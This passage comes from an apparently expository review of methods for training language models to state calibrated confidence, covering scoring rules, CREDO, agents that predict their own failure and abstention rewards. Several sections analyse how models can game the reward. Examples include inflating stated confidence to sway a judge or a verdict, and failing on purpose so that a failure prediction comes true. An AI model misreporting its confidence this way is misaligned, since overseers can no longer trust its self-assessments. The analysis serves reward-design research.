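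Lee and Lee's own method recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced Qwen's ECE on unfamiliar questions from 20 points to 16. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, it loses reward if the two figures differ, and when the answer is wrong, it loses reward for confidence in the reasoning. These extra penalties make the rule slightly improper. For instance, if each has a weight of 0.5, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 44%. Lowering stated confidence can improve measured calibration when training would otherwise leave the model overconfident, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

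In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic rule, limiting the confidence values so that the penalty stayed finite. They had Llama-3-8B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence from 0 to 10, and trained only the confidence step. Before training, its ECE was 35 points and its AUROC 0.59. Training substantially improved its calibration, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. PPO-M, which retrains the reward model instead, left ECE at 33 points on the same trivia questions.

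Confidence figures that a model writes as text cluster on a few values, and training can adjust them only through the reward. CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, instead reserves two tokens for high and low confidence and calculates the figure from their relative probabilities. This figure varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so developers can train it directly towards a target. The target combines the attempt's own result with the average result of several attempts at the same question.

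In one run on maths problems, Qwen3-8B trained with CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 9 points and an AUROC of 0.93. With Damani and colleagues' reward, it averaged 68.2%, 16 points and 0.83 over three runs. CREDO kept its advantage when models trained on programming were tested on maths problems, with an ECE of 12 points, compared with 17 for the combined reward and 34 for correctness-only training. Better confidence estimates also make it easier to decide which answers to accept. Among the half of maths answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 92.7% with correctness-only training.

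### Agents that predict failure or avoid it

An agent's self-assessment needs to predict whether the whole task will succeed, rather than whether the next step looks sensible. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household chores and had it state, at every step, the chance that the attempt would succeed. The final result determined the score for every step.

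Before training, average confidence across all steps was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. Four versions of the reward lowered average confidence to between 8% and 16%, and ECE fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. We would expect this if the original error was largely due to a lack of information.

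The agent also got better at telling tasks apart, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This gain came from learning which tasks it tends to fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training had not clearly improved the agent's ability to distinguish them. In a second environment, a text adventure game, training did improve this ability early in the attempt.

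In one of the four rewards, a small addition shifts the best report substantially. To keep the agent from always stating 0% or 100%, this reward includes a bonus of 0.4 × *c*(1 − *c*), which favours a stated probability *c* near 50%. With that bonus, the best report is (*p* + 0.2)/1.4, where *p* is the true chance. When *p* is 5.7%, the best report is 18.4%, which is 12.7 points too high. The agent trained with this reward ended with an ECE of 11.5, so most of its remaining error may have come from the reward.

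In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to attempt a problem, without asking them for a confidence figure. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and an amount *s* in between for a safe fallback, such as admitting that the model couldn't solve the problem. In theory, a model should attempt a problem when its chance of success is above *s*, but ordinary training sometimes produced a model that always took the fallback. Once nearly every response is a fallback, training has almost no other results to learn from.

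Their solution was to maximise

(1 − *s*) × log(success rate) + *s* × log(1 − error rate)

for each problem. The first term falls without limit as successes disappear, so training keeps pushing the model to try. Working through the formula, the model should still attempt everything it has at least a chance *s* of solving. Below that, it should attempt a fraction (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *s* = 0.8 and a 20% chance of success, that is one time in four.

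On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model mostly stopped answering problems it would have got wrong. It also had more successes and fewer errors than a model that was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and abstained whenever its stated confidence was too low. In Minesweeper, where one bad move ends the game, a reward for stopping safely even raised the success rate, from 67.4% to 77.4%.

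### When nobody can check the result reliably

All of these methods require knowing whether the work succeeded. Developers use judges mainly where they can't check the result automatically, which is also where an appearance reward is most likely. They could check a random sample by hand, but the penalty would then apply to only some tasks. If a judge rewards confidence at a rate of *b* = 0.2 on every task and the developer applies the Brier penalty to one task in ten, the penalty's effective weight is 0.1, and the model maximizes its expected reward by always reporting 100% confidence. The penalty on the checked tasks would have to be ten times as large to bring the inflation back to 10 points, and the reward for correctness would have to rise with it.

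A proper scoring rule trains a model to predict how likely the checker is to accept its answer, so the checker's mistakes can distort the model's stated confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer. By that standard, "4 July 1776" passes when the right answer is "4 July 1789". Suppose a judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. A model with a 30% chance of success then maximizes its expected score by stating 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20% = 42.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points too high even though the rule gives no bonus for confidence.

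The problem gets worse if the stated confidence affects the verdict. Proper rules are designed for forecasts that can't change what they predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when forecasts can change the outcome, these rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating it. Suppose a judge accepts work half the time if the model states 0% confidence, 90% of the time if it states 100%, and proportionally in between. Stating 83% matches the resulting acceptance rate and gives an average Brier penalty of 0.14. Stating 100% is less accurate, but it makes the verdict more predictable and lowers the average penalty to 0.10.

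Chan proposes a class of rules that removes this incentive. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for yes-or-no outcomes, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, developers can choose a scoring rule that brings the highest-scoring report as close as they like to an accurate one. But an accurate prediction of a gullible judge's verdict isn't an accurate self-assessment, so hiding the model's reported confidence from the judge is better.

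### Stakes outside the score

A forecaster may also care what people do with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall, and who gains if the mayor expects rain and moves a ceremony indoors. Even small stakes of this kind can distort reports a lot. Suppose users accept any work that an agent rates at 75% or more, and acceptance is worth 0.01 to the agent. Under a Brier penalty with *k* = 1, overstating by 10 points lowers the agent's expected score by 0.01, so the agent should state 75% whenever its true chance is between 65% and 75%.

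Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the stake from the forecaster's payment. For a bonus of *b* × *c*, the developer would deduct the same amount. Deducting the exact amount requires knowing *b*, but a good estimate still helps. If *b* is 0.2 and the developer deducts 0.15 × *c*, the inflation falls from 10 points to 2.5.

Stakes that experimenters overlook can make people look more overconfident than they are. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) asked 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich to estimate their chances of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. Each estimate determined how likely the student was to bet on the quiz instead of an alternative. The alternative was a random draw for half the students and depended on their performance on an earlier memory task for the rest. In both versions, the students included in the analysis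 had the best chance of winning the money if they answered honestly.

The average should have been about 50%. It was 64.2% when the alternative was a random draw and 54.5% when it was the student's own earlier performance. Students apparently liked betting on themselves enough to overstate their chances, and lost money as a result. Benoît and colleagues conclude that at least 9.7 of the 14.2 points of apparent overconfidence, or 68%, were deliberate exaggeration. The second version was also more complicated, though, which may have pulled some answers towards 50%. The earlier experiment by Benoît, Dubra and Moore, in which students' estimates averaged 67.2%, also used random draws, so exaggeration may explain some of that excess too.

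Their model of the students also covers people who enjoy making a high claim. If a claim of *p* is worth *n* × *p* to someone, her best report under a Brier-type rule is her true belief plus *n*/2, which is *b*/(2*k*) with *b* = *n* and *k* = 1. Under the method the experiment used, her best report is her true belief plus *n*. Two payment schemes that would both make honesty the best choice for someone without this enjoyment can therefore differ by a factor of two in how much she exaggerates.

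### Keeping the self-assessment apart from the work

The limit on *k* exists because a single reward trains both the answer and the confidence figure. If the confidence score never trains the answer, a model can't learn to give wrong answers to get a better score, and the developer can make the penalty as heavy as necessary. Bani-Harouni and colleagues separated the two by fixing the answer before training the confidence figure, while Ma and colleagues rewarded each part of the text separately.

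*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that relies even less on the reward. The developer has the starting model attempt each question several times and calculates its success rate. The developer then replaces the confidence stated in each response with a figure based on that rate and on the result of that attempt, and trains the model on the edited text. The model doesn't choose the figure, so no judge can favour a high one. But the success rate was measured on the starting model, so the figures will be out of date if later training improves the model's abilities.

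Keeping the reward for self-assessment separate from the reward for the work is harder when the self-assessment comes first. An agent that predicts failure can make the prediction come true by failing, so the score for the prediction must not train the work that follows. Separate rewards also cover only the part of the output that states the probability of success. If a judge rewards confident wording, the model can still learn to write that everything works next to an honest estimate of 40%.

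### Does the training correct beliefs or only reports?

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting accurate probabilities, regardless of the internal estimate it uses to make decisions. Training with such a rule could therefore stop a model from overstating its confidence, or teach a model with distorted beliefs to report more accurate probabilities, without changing the model's decisions.

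The results suggest that training can improve how well a model ranks its chances of success, as well as lower its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues' model became better at ranking answers on kinds of question it hadn't trained on, and Hathidara's agent learned to rank tasks before it had received any feedback from them. Some of the information needed for this ranking was probably in the models already. When the CREDO researchers took a correctness-only model and averaged over the probabilities of all the confidence figures it might have written, instead of using a single written figure, its AUROC on maths rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Its ECE hardly changed, falling from 20 points to 19. The model's output probabilities therefore contained a better ranking than its stated confidence showed, but not a calibrated estimate.

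These results don't establish that the models act on their improved confidence figures. In the tests of CREDO, a program kept the most confident answers and discarded the rest, so the model made no decisions itself. Hathidara's agent could recognise hopeless tasks from the first step, but it had no option to hand them over. Arora and colleagues changed what models do but didn't measure the confidence they would have stated. Researchers could test whether improving stated confidence changes behaviour by training only the confidence figure and then running the accept-or-decline test from the experiment proposed earlier.
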